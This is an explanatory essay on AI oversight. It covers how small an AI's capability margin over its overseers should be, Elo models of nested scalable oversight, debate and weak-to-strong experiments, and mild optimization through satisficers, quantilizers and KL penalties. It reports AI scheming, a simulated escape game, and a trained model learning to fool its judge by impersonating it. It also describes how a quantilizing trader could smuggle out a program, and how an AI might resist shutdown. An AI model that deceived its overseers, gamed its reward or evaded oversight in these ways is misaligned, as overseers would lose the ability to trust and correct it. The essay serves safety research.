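A developer who has measured an AI's margin accurately still needs to know whether it is small enough. That depends on why the margin is being kept small, which is usually so that a weaker overseer can still judge the AI's work. The fifth premise, that a small margin is safer than a large one, is therefore partly a claim about how much better than its overseers an AI can be before they can no longer judge its work.

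### The case for staying close to the minimum

Redwood Research argues for a small margin as part of a plan for deferring to AIs, which means letting them do virtually all the work of building safe successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. It wants the first AIs given this work to be only slightly more capable than the work requires, and probably no more capable than top human experts.

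The main reason to keep an AI's margin over humans small is the risk of scheming. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own, and Redwood Research expects this to become more likely as general ability rises. Weaker AIs are also easier to oversee on any given task, so training is more likely to make them pursue what people want. If training fails, a weaker AI has a harder time seizing power. A thief can also do less with a stolen copy of a weaker AI.

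Redwood Research mostly dismisses the objection that a more capable AI would finish the safety work sooner, because developers will need at least a few months to make deference safe at all. After that, it matters little whether the AI works 20 or 500 times faster than people. The small margin in this plan applies only to the quality of the AI's thinking, since even an AI at the level of human experts might run more than 30 times faster than they do.

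A more serious problem is that the minimum may not be close to human level. Safety research may require learning from scarce data as efficiently as top experts do. An AI that learned that efficiently might become far better than people in many fields just by studying more data than anyone can in a lifetime. Even an AI slightly above the minimum would then have a large margin over humans.

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a similar target, a "sweet spot" of ability in which AIs can radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Carlsmith suggests that if developers can hold back progress only for a limited time, this range is a good place to do it, because AIs could use the extra time for safety work. But the range might not exist, since any AI that is useful enough may already be too dangerous. Developers might also pass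 through it too quickly, or fail to get useful safety work out of AIs that are capable of it.

The top of Carlsmith's range depends on both precautions and the AI. Better computer security, for example, would raise it even if the AI's margin over humans stayed the same. Full deference lies above the range, because people who defer fully to AIs could no longer stop them if the AIs proved hostile. The two proposals therefore recommend different levels of ability, and neither gives a number.

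### A model with two kinds of Elo rating

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify how small a margin oversight needs. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger AI that tries to get something past it. They use each AI model's rating on Arena, the chatbot-voting site, as its *general Elo*. For each type of contest, a model also has two *task Elos*, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, which come from playing the models against each other. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between the overseer's task Elo and the evader's into the overseer's chance of winning.

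A curve with three straight pieces links a model's general Elo, g, to its task Elo:

- E₁, if g is below a threshold g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and a second threshold g₂
- E₂, if g is above g₂

Below g₁ a model is too weak to play the game sensibly, so small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general Elo adds α points of task Elo. Above g₂ the model plays as well as the game allows. If g₁ is 1100, g₂ is 1300, E₁ is 800 and α is 1.5, then a model with a general Elo of 1200 has a task Elo of 950, and every model at or above 1300 has a task Elo of 1100.

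Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a simple counting game that has a perfect strategy. Models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings were roughly flat, then rose, then levelled off once the programs played perfectly.

If the overseer and the AI are both on the upper flat piece, the AI can become much more capable in general without becoming harder to oversee at that task. An overseer on the lower flat piece is close to useless. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) gives an example of such a floor. Six of seven AI judges ranked a set of debating models in the same order, but the weakest judge could not tell the debaters apart.

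The main experiments used four games: a party game about finding a hidden liar, a debate in front of a judge, a search for hidden faults in computer code, and a simulated escape attempt. Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the AI's general Elo were 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
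| Hidden liar | 13.5% |
| Faults in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

A 400-point Elo gap gives the weaker player a 9.1% chance of winning. Oversight would succeed equally often if each point of general Elo were worth one point of task Elo and neither role had an advantage. In three of the games, oversight succeeds only slightly more often than that. Its success rate in debate is much higher, but the judge there chooses between two answers and does barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

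These percentages are rough, and the study is more useful for its method. The models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated. Arena ratings also partly reflect style. No human acted as overseer, and the evaders were models instructed to deceive. Many of the faults they hid in code would have been obvious to a person.

### Chains of small steps

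An overseer might divide a large capability gap into small ones. People could check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, then trust that AI to check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

The calculation is simplest when a point of general Elo is worth one point of task Elo in both roles. Let G be the total general gap and n the number of equal steps. Let b be the overseer's *role advantage*, the lead in task Elo that an overseer would have over an evader of the same general ability. The chain then succeeds with probability

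p = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − b)/400))]ⁿ

The table works this out for three cases.

| Steps | Gap 400, no role advantage | Gap 400, role advantage 400 | Gap 1,200, role advantage 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 16.8% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 44.0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.5% | 16.2% |

If the overseer has no role advantage, adding steps only lowers the chance that oversight succeeds. However small the steps are, the overseer faces an evader at least as strong as itself and wins each contest at most half the time, so its chance of winning all ten contests in a ten-step process is at most about one in a thousand. With a role advantage, smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, and up to a point this outweighs the risk of adding another contest. The best number of steps grows with the gap, from two for a gap of 400 points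 to six for a gap of 1,200.

Overseers and evaders may also gain from general ability at different rates. In the code game, evaders gained more, and Engels and colleagues found that two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps. For larger gaps a single step was best, though its chance of success was poor. In the other three games overseers gained more, so the best number of steps kept rising as the gap grew.

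In the table, even the best chain across the 1,200-point gap fails about four times in five. For a ten-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99% of the time, which requires the overseer to be about 790 Elo points *ahead* at the task. Small steps in general ability are therefore not enough, because overseeing also has to be much easier than evading oversight.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. If one AI slips past its overseer and then oversees the next AI, it might help that successor do the same, so that one failure leads to more. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this but tested only single steps. They also note that the risk accumulates if developers repeat the whole process. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of no failures drops below half after seven repetitions.

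### Experiments that vary the gap

Results from some training experiments also support keeping the gap small. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's judgments. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. But the larger supervisor was probably also a better teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra improvement came from the smaller gap.

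Results on debate show that the size of the gap is a poor guide by itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI judges decide whether a stronger model's answers were correct. The stronger model either argued for its answer alone or faced a second copy of itself acting as a critic, which could agree or disagree. The table compares how many problems each model solved on its own with how much adding the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones.

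| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gap in points | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +7 to +14 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | No clear change |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | No clear change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | +16 |
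| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | +14 |

Two pairs with almost identical gaps had different results, and the critic helped in both pairs with very large gaps. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. A judge that starts far behind has more to gain, so it can improve and still be unreliable.

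Debate can help people judge answers even when the debating AIs are far more capable than they are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), non-experts read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Their accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, a limited benefit given that guessing would have scored 50%. It did not rise when a single AI argued for one answer. None of the small open-weight AI judges, which were also far weaker than the debaters, improved significantly after debate, and one fell from 72% to 48%. The size of the gap therefore did not by itself determine whether debate helped.

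The best method of oversight may also change with the gap, so a gap that is tolerable for one method could be too large for another. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average and lowered those of two stronger judges by about 3%.

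All of these judges faced models that had not trained against them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker, unchanging AI judge accepted its answers. The judge could solve 67% of the problems itself. The model's accuracy started slightly below that, peaked at 73%, then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

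The Go experiments suggested that an AI with a small margin can defeat an overseer it has trained against, and this is an actual case. The model defeated the judge even though it was only about six percentage points better at solving the problems.

Adding a critic helped considerably. The model's accuracy reached 75% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 77% for a model trained on the correct answers. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the model learned to fool it sooner, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for most of the loss. The protection also depended on details such as a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right.

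Developers have little practical experience with these oversight methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### When checking is easier than doing

The best argument for tolerating a large margin is that people can often check work they could not have done. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be beyond any person, but anyone with a calculator program can check the factors by multiplying them. An AI's margin at factoring could therefore be very large without making its answers harder to check.

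Most work isn't like this. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some false claims are easy to catch because they break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, a formal specification or a well-indexed fact. A business strategy or a theory of how to align AI can be wrong without doing any of these. Redwood Research expects the most important work in deference to be of this kind, so it doubts that people can check it effectively.

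On difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (2025), AI models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. This gives some grounds for optimism, since it suggests that a checker may not need to be as capable as the AI it checks. But this is a low bar, because a checker that approves every step would match the solver without catching any errors. If 60% of the steps are correct, that checker is right 60% of the time.

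The number of errors a checker catches also depends on which model made them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models check one another's answers. In mathematics, one large model rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a much stronger model's. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones often made one early mistake and reasoned consistently from it. On the hardest problems, more capable checkers did little better than weaker ones.

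Stronger AIs also make fewer mistakes, which can offset the lower detection rate. Suppose the weak model gets 50 problems in 100 wrong and the strong one gets 20 wrong. At those detection rates, the overseer misses about the same number of errors from each, 16 from the weak model and 17 from the strong one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one hidden error can do. A publisher that uses AI to draft crossword clues can tolerate 17 bad clues in 100. If an AI is deliberately hiding a fault in the software that controls its own access to the internet, even one missed fault may be unacceptable. A reviewer who catches 99% of such attempts has only a 37% chance of catching all of 100 independent attempts. Keeping the AI at the reviewer's own level would not solve this, because the chance of missing a fault also depends on whether hiding faults is easier than finding them. If neither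 were easier, the reviewer would miss half of them.

### What a tolerable margin would look like

The simplified Elo model shows what kind of number a tolerable margin is. If a single act of oversight has to succeed with probability s, the largest general gap the overseer can tolerate is

G = b − 400 × log₁₀( s / (1 − s) )

where b is again the overseer's role advantage.

| Required success | Role advantage 0 | Role advantage 400 | Role advantage 1,000 |
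|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 90% | −382 | 18 | 618 |
| 99% | −798 | −398 | 202 |
| 99.9% | −1,200 | −800 | −200 |

A negative margin means the overseer has to be more capable than the AI. An overseer with a role advantage of 400 points could tolerate an AI 400 points above it if catching half of all bad work were enough. If the overseer had to catch 99%, the AI would have to be about 400 points below it. The acceptable margin therefore depends on the purpose, and for some purposes even a margin of zero is too large.

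A developer could measure how often oversight fails instead of using general ratings. Testers would plant errors in an AI's work and count how many the overseer missed. If the overseer caught all of 300 planted errors, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of errors like those. The errors would have to be as well hidden as the AI could make them, and the developer would need to repeat the test whenever the AI improved or had trained against that overseer. The tolerable margin would be the largest one at which the overseer still passed the test.

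## Mild optimization and quantilizers

A developer who knows how small the margin has to be still needs a way to keep it that small. One family of proposals limits how strongly an AI optimizes for its goal, which requires a way to measure that.

### Optimization measured in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested a measure. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, find the share that are at least as good as the one it reached, and take

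bits = log₂(1 / share)

A courier who takes the fourth fastest of 1,024 possible routes has chosen one of the best 1 in 256, which is 8 bits of optimization. Taking the fastest route would be 10 bits. An outcome in the best one in a million is about 20 bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

Yudkowsky's measure compares an outcome with chance, so any competent person scores highly. To compare an AI with people, a tester could replace the list of possible outcomes with the outcomes people reach. If only 1% of experienced couriers find a route at least as fast as the AI's, the AI's margin over them is 6.6 bits.

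Like percentiles, this measure ignores the size of a lead. If the AI's route is faster than any courier's, the share is zero and the formula gives infinity. Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised other objections. The measure depends heavily on the number of outcomes listed, so adding 1,024 very slow routes would give the courier an extra bit for the same drive. It also ignores how much the agent searched. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems.

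Bits are more useful for limiting optimization than for measuring it. A developer may not know how many bits of optimization an AI has used, but can still require it to choose at random from the best 1 in 20 human actions.

### The case for stopping short

*Mild optimization* means pursuing a goal well enough without trying to get the highest possible score on it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected score, might then guard the car forever to make it slightly more certain that the car is pink.

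Mildness differs from low impact. An AI told to keep its side effects as small as possible will work as hard as it can on that, and might do strange things to remove the last trace of a side effect.

Recent theory supports limiting how far an AI optimizes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI that maximizes a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An incompetent AI is safe under the same conditions, as when a robot with an untrained controller falls over and does nothing else. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score may rearrange the world to raise it. Marklund and colleagues also show that constraining the AI's capabilities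 to the right level between these extremes prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

But proving that a good setting exists doesn't tell a developer where it is. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization set on principle, before anyone sees the damage.

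### Why "good enough" allows extreme plans

The economist Herbert Simon described an early form of mild optimization in the 1950s. A *satisficer* takes the first option that passes some threshold instead of looking for the best one. Arbital explains why this doesn't rule out extreme plans, even for a task like painting a car, where satisficing seems suitable.

Suppose first that the developer caps the score, so that it is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars then earn nothing, but the AI can never be quite certain of success, and a plan with a 99.99% chance still has a higher expected score than one with a 99.9% chance. An AI that maximizes the capped score could therefore use any amount of energy and material to raise its chance of success by another fraction of a percent.

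A threshold on the expected score removes that incentive. If any plan with at least a 95% chance of success will do, the AI can buy a tin of paint, use it and stop. But seizing the paint factory and posting guards round the car might have a 99.999999% chance, which also meets the threshold. The rule doesn't favour either plan, so the result depends on which one the AI considers first. If plans come up in roughly the order a person would think of them, the AI will probably choose the tin of paint. If its search finds the highest-scoring plans first, it will behave like a maximizer.

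A satisficer may also build a maximizer, or turn itself into one, since a maximizer is very likely to achieve the satisficer's goal. Arbital therefore describes satisficing as not *reflectively stable*, meaning that a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing and also approve of replacing it.

### Aiming at a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, in a project called SatisfIA, replace the threshold with a target. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces designs in which a developer gives the AI a constraint to satisfy, called an *aspiration*, instead of a quantity to maximize. The aspiration might be an expected output of 100 paperclips. An AI that could make either 80 or 120 might toss a coin to choose between them, which gives 100 on average. A plan expected to produce a million paperclips would miss the target, as would a plan that produces none.

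Among mild optimizers, this design comes closest to letting a developer set a small margin directly. If people make 95 paperclips an hour, the developer can set the target at 100.

The target only covers the score, though, and some of the many ways to average 100 paperclips an hour are harmful. An AI with a modest target might still stop people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. The design also needs a reliable score, which much important work lacks.

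### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that restricts the means as well as the result while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* summarizes the idea. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions in a reference distribution, called the base distribution. It works in four steps:

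1. Take a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each action in the same situation.
2. Rank the actions by their expected proxy reward.
3. Starting from the best, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q.
4. Choose one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches 0, it tends toward the highest-scoring action that people ever take. An approximate quantilizer is easy to build for anyone who can sample from the base distribution. For q = 0.05, a program could draw 1,000 actions, score them and pick one of the best 50 at random.

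In the earlier bug example, 1 programmer in 100 gets the best score by deleting the failing test. A maximizer would always delete the test. The quantilizer's behaviour depends on q.

| q | Chance of deleting the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

The pattern in the table is general. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. It never takes the other actions. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) If P is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's policy, then for every action a,

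Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

A limit on expected harm follows directly. Let c(a) be the cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and assume that costs are never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The bound holds for every cost function, so the developer doesn't need to list the ways things could go wrong, only to know that people in the same situation do little harm on average. One action by a quantilizer with q = 0.05 carries no more expected harm than twenty people each making one attempt.

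### The sense in which quantilizing is optimal

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more expected reward under the same guarantee. Suppose a developer requires the expected cost to stay within 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. Because all of the cost might fall on a single action, the rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To get the most reward under that cap, the rule gives the best-scoring action the highest probability allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

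A commenter quoted in *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work. Keeping a system near a safe policy is now a common idea. Chatbot training, for example, often penalizes KL divergence from the original model. The theorem adds a proof that quantilizing is the best a developer can do when they know only that the base policy does little harm on average.

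In the bug example, a developer who suspects that the highest-scoring 1% of repairs are mostly cheats could do better by discarding those as well and having the AI choose from the next 9%. The AI would then never delete a test.

### A task that people sometimes manage

Suppose people who attempt a task succeed 1 time in 20 and cause a disaster 1 time in a million. A developer sets q to 0.05. If the score ranks every success above every failure, the AI keeps only the successful attempts and succeeds almost every time. Disaster becomes at most 20 times as likely, or 1 in 50,000. A maximizer might cause the disaster every time if the disastrous plan had the highest score.

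For harder tasks q has to be smaller, and the bound weakens in proportion.

| People succeed | q for near-certain success | Disaster at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 20 | 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 time in a million | 0.000001 | No limit |
| 1 time in a billion | 0.000000001 | No limit |

In the last row, the formula gives an upper bound of 1,000 on the chance of disaster, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks at which people succeed much more often than they do serious harm. It offers no protection on tasks at which people almost never succeed, such as designing a cure for a disease in one attempt. A superhuman AI would be most valuable for those tasks.

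The same arithmetic applies to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. If people respond to a request by building a powerful maximizer 1 time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does so at most 1 time in 50 million, however well the maximizer would perform. This protection depends on delegation being rare in the base distribution. Delegation would be common in a base distribution drawn from people who routinely hand work to AI agents.

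### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap. If only one apple is rotten, the pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. The difficulty is finding a heap that can be trusted to contain so few rotten apples.

The obvious source is a model trained to imitate people, but the writing it learns from includes fraud, sabotage and stories about scheming machines. Asking for an exceptionally capable answer may then favour imitating a brilliant, malicious person or a hostile AI over imitating a decent professional.

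If the model imitating people causes disasters more often than they do, the bound also rises in proportion. If people cause a disaster 1 time in a million but the model does so 1 time in 10,000, the bound at q = 0.05 rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. To be 95% confident that the model's rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million samples without a disaster, and would have to be able to recognize a disaster in any of them.

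Defenders of quantilizers reply that quantilizing only has to be safer than maximizing a score with no human reference, not safer than the imitation model itself. Even a flawed imitation may be enough for that. This reply is good when the task needs only light selection, say q = 0.1, but weak when q is tiny, because the AI is then choosing among the rarest things the model produces, where the imitation is likely to be least accurate.

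MIRI's summary mentions a problem that would remain even with a perfect model of human behaviour: ordinary actions may have very large consequences that nobody intends. Suppose half of them eventually do 100 units of good and half do 100 units of harm. People break even on average, but their expected harm, without subtracting the good, is 50 units. With q = 0.1, the bound on the AI's expected harm is ten times that, or 500 units, even though the worst possible result is 100. The AI might therefore keep only harmful actions and still stay within the bound.

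### Many decisions in a row

Most work involves many decisions, and the bound weakens quickly if an AI quantilizes them one at a time. Each choice can become 1/q times as likely, so a particular sequence of T choices can become (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1, a sequence of six choices can become a million times as likely.

Taylor illustrates this with an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. If people are equally likely to do either, even complete control over each choice only doubles its probability, which seems harmless. But another computer might record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then run the record as a program after a million minutes. By choosing its trades, the AI could then write and launch any million-bit program, including a dangerous AI.

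The AI could instead quantilize once, over complete plans. The factor then stays at 1/q, but the AI gains much less on each decision. For example, if human scores on each of 100 unrelated tasks follow a bell curve, an AI that picks from the best 5% of answers to each task has an average score at about the 98th percentile of people, and the factor in its bound is 20¹⁰⁰. An AI that picks from the best 5% of complete sets of 100 answers has a factor of only 20, but its average score is at about the 58th percentile.

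Vanessa Kosoy worked out a compromise called a *quantilal policy*. She assumes that the AI moves among a finite number of situations, or states, and that hidden harm depends only on which states it visits. Her rule therefore compares the share of time the AI spends in each state with the share under a human reference policy, and balances expected reward against the largest ratio between the two. If the largest ratio is 20 and people spend 1 minute in 1,000 in some state, the AI spends at most 20 minutes in 1,000 there, however long it runs. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find a quantilal policy in time that grows manageably (polynomially) with the size of the problem, as it can for ordinary optimization.

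Kosoy's assumption fails for the share trader because the harm comes from the whole sequence of trades. The assumption would hold if the recorded file were counted as part of the state. But the number of states would then be astronomical, and the AI would again have to stay close to human behaviour over complete sequences, which allows only small gains.

### Quantilizers and optimizers with limited output

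Some critics argue that a quantilizer is only an ordinary optimizer with a limit on its output. Suppose an optimizer can use n bits to describe its plan, and does so by giving the plan's number in a list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution. A list somewhat longer than 2ⁿ almost certainly includes a plan from the best 1 in 2ⁿ, and that plan's number takes only slightly more than n bits to write. The optimizer can therefore do about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ.

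The argument also works in the other direction if plans are like computer programs and the base distribution favours short ones. The best n-bit program then has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q of about that size does at least as well as the optimizer. Safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found this unsatisfactory, so the critics conclude that quantilizers are unsatisfactory too.

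The equivalence is about performance, however. The harm depends on where the list of plans comes from, so a small number of bits is safe only when the options they select among are mostly safe. If an optimizer picks the best of 20 randomly chosen human proposals, any disastrous plan is at most 20 times as likely as it was among human proposals, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.05. If the optimizer can instead send any 4-bit message to a powerful machine, one of the 16 messages might do enormous damage, and the optimizer might send that one every time.

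### When quantilizing is the right rule

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a developer should quantilize, imitate people or maximize the score. Carey splits an action's true value into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Human demonstrations are *adequate* if their hidden part averages at least −k. The rule with the highest guaranteed result depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

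| Hidden part of an action's value | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can be extremely bad, but only limitedly good | Quantilizing |
| Can be extremely good, but only limitedly bad | Either imitating people or maximizing the score |
| Can be extremely good or extremely bad | Imitating people |

Quantilizing has no guarantee in the last case because hidden benefits can offset hidden harm in the average. Suppose a delivery firm scores its drivers on speed. Careful drivers do good that the score misses, which offsets the damage reckless drivers do, so the average looks fine. Selecting the fastest deliveries removes the careful drivers, so nothing offsets the damage from the reckless ones who remain.

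If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's guaranteed result is the average score of the actions it keeps, minus k/q. For example, suppose human scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the hidden loss in human work averages 0.2.

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
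| 0.1 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.02 | 9.9 | 10.0 | −0.1 |

The best value of q here is 0.2, but finding it requires knowing the hidden loss. If that loss averages 2 instead of 0.2, q = 0.2 guarantees only −1, while imitation guarantees 3. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a different way to prevent reward gaming, identifies quantilization's main shortcoming as the difficulty of judging what is "good enough". A developer who tunes q by watching the score will get no warning, because the score keeps rising as q falls. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

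### Experiments

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested quantilizing in a simple simulated grid. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and a faulty tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. After a million steps, an agent using a standard learning method had spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent collected a similar amount of visible reward and far more true reward, although its results varied much more.

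An agent that divided its time equally among four goal tiles and the faulty one would average 0.92 in visible reward and 0.72 in true reward. With only one goal tile, its average true reward would fall to 0.45. The best setting for the quantilizer changed with the number of goal tiles, which a developer wouldn't know outside a toy world.

Carey ran harder tests with human demonstrations on three tasks. In the first, a car has to climb out of a valley, and the proxy reward is how far to the right it is. In the second, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the proxy reward is how far it leans. The third is a pinball game in which a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents that learned to maximize the proxy reward gamed it in all three tasks and did badly on the true measure. Quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring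 demonstrations, did better than those agents in each task.

The quantilizers did not clearly beat plain imitation, which is the more important comparison for a developer who already has human demonstrations. With the hopping robot, imitating the best 1% of attempts was much better than imitating all of them, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of them was pinball, the only task that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games, compared with 38 of the 3,835 hopping attempts.

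### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), considers satisficers and quantilizers and expects the drawbacks of each to outweigh its benefits, because they restrict an AI's planning and execution on harmless tasks as much as on dangerous ones. The plan also says that most methods for limiting optimization had not been tested on the most advanced systems. The exception was the method in *MONA*, which trains an AI over short stretches of work and has an overseer approve each step, so that the AI has no incentive to set up a trick that would earn it reward later.

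How much performance quantilizing sacrifices depends on the task. It sacrifices almost nothing on a task where people succeed 1 time in 20, since the AI still succeeds nearly every time, but it sacrifices the whole benefit on a task where nobody has ever succeeded. A developer who wants a small margin should expect to give up some performance, because an AI that does as well as it can may be far better than people. A competitor who doesn't share that aim has no reason to accept the loss.

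Quantilizers also face practical obstacles. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. An author replying to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called how to train one an open problem. Drawing samples and choosing among the best avoids training, but it takes at least 1/q samples for each decision. Twenty samples take little compute, but a billion would be too many for most purposes.

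### What q fixes

The parameter q sets where an AI's actions fall within the range of reference behaviour. If the reference is human behaviour and q is 0.05, the AI takes actions that people sometimes take and that score in the top 5%. The developer can apply this rule without measuring the AI's margin over humans.

But the same q can give very different margins over people. On a task where people succeed 1 time in 20, q = 0.05 can raise the success rate by 95 percentage points, while on a task where they succeed 9 times in 10, it can add at most 10. The margin also depends on what counts as one action. An AI that quantilizes over complete plans can only do things that some person might have done, so it can't outperform the best human attempt. If it quantilizes every small step instead, it can outperform everyone, because no person is at their best at every step. And if the reference policy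 is a model that already outperforms people, the AI keeps that model's entire margin even at q = 1.

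## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Quantilizers are still mostly theoretical, but chatbot developers have long used a related rule. They take a model that has learned to predict text and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further so that its answers score better. During this training, they apply a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from the original. They usually do this to keep the training from making the model worse. The same penalty could keep an AI's margin over humans small if the original model were at human level and a given divergence from it allowed only limited improvement.

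### The objective and its solution

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. Let P be the policy in training, Q the reference policy and r(x) the proxy reward for an output x. Training tries to maximize

average r(x) under P − β × D(P‖Q)

The objective subtracts β from the average score for each nat of KL divergence between the policy and the reference. If β is 0.5, a change that moves the policy 2 nats from the reference improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 1.

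Without the penalty, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring output every time, even if many others were nearly as good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and show how the penalty prevents it. With the penalty, the best policy is

P(x) = Q(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior belief about what a good output looks like, and the score is evidence that updates it.

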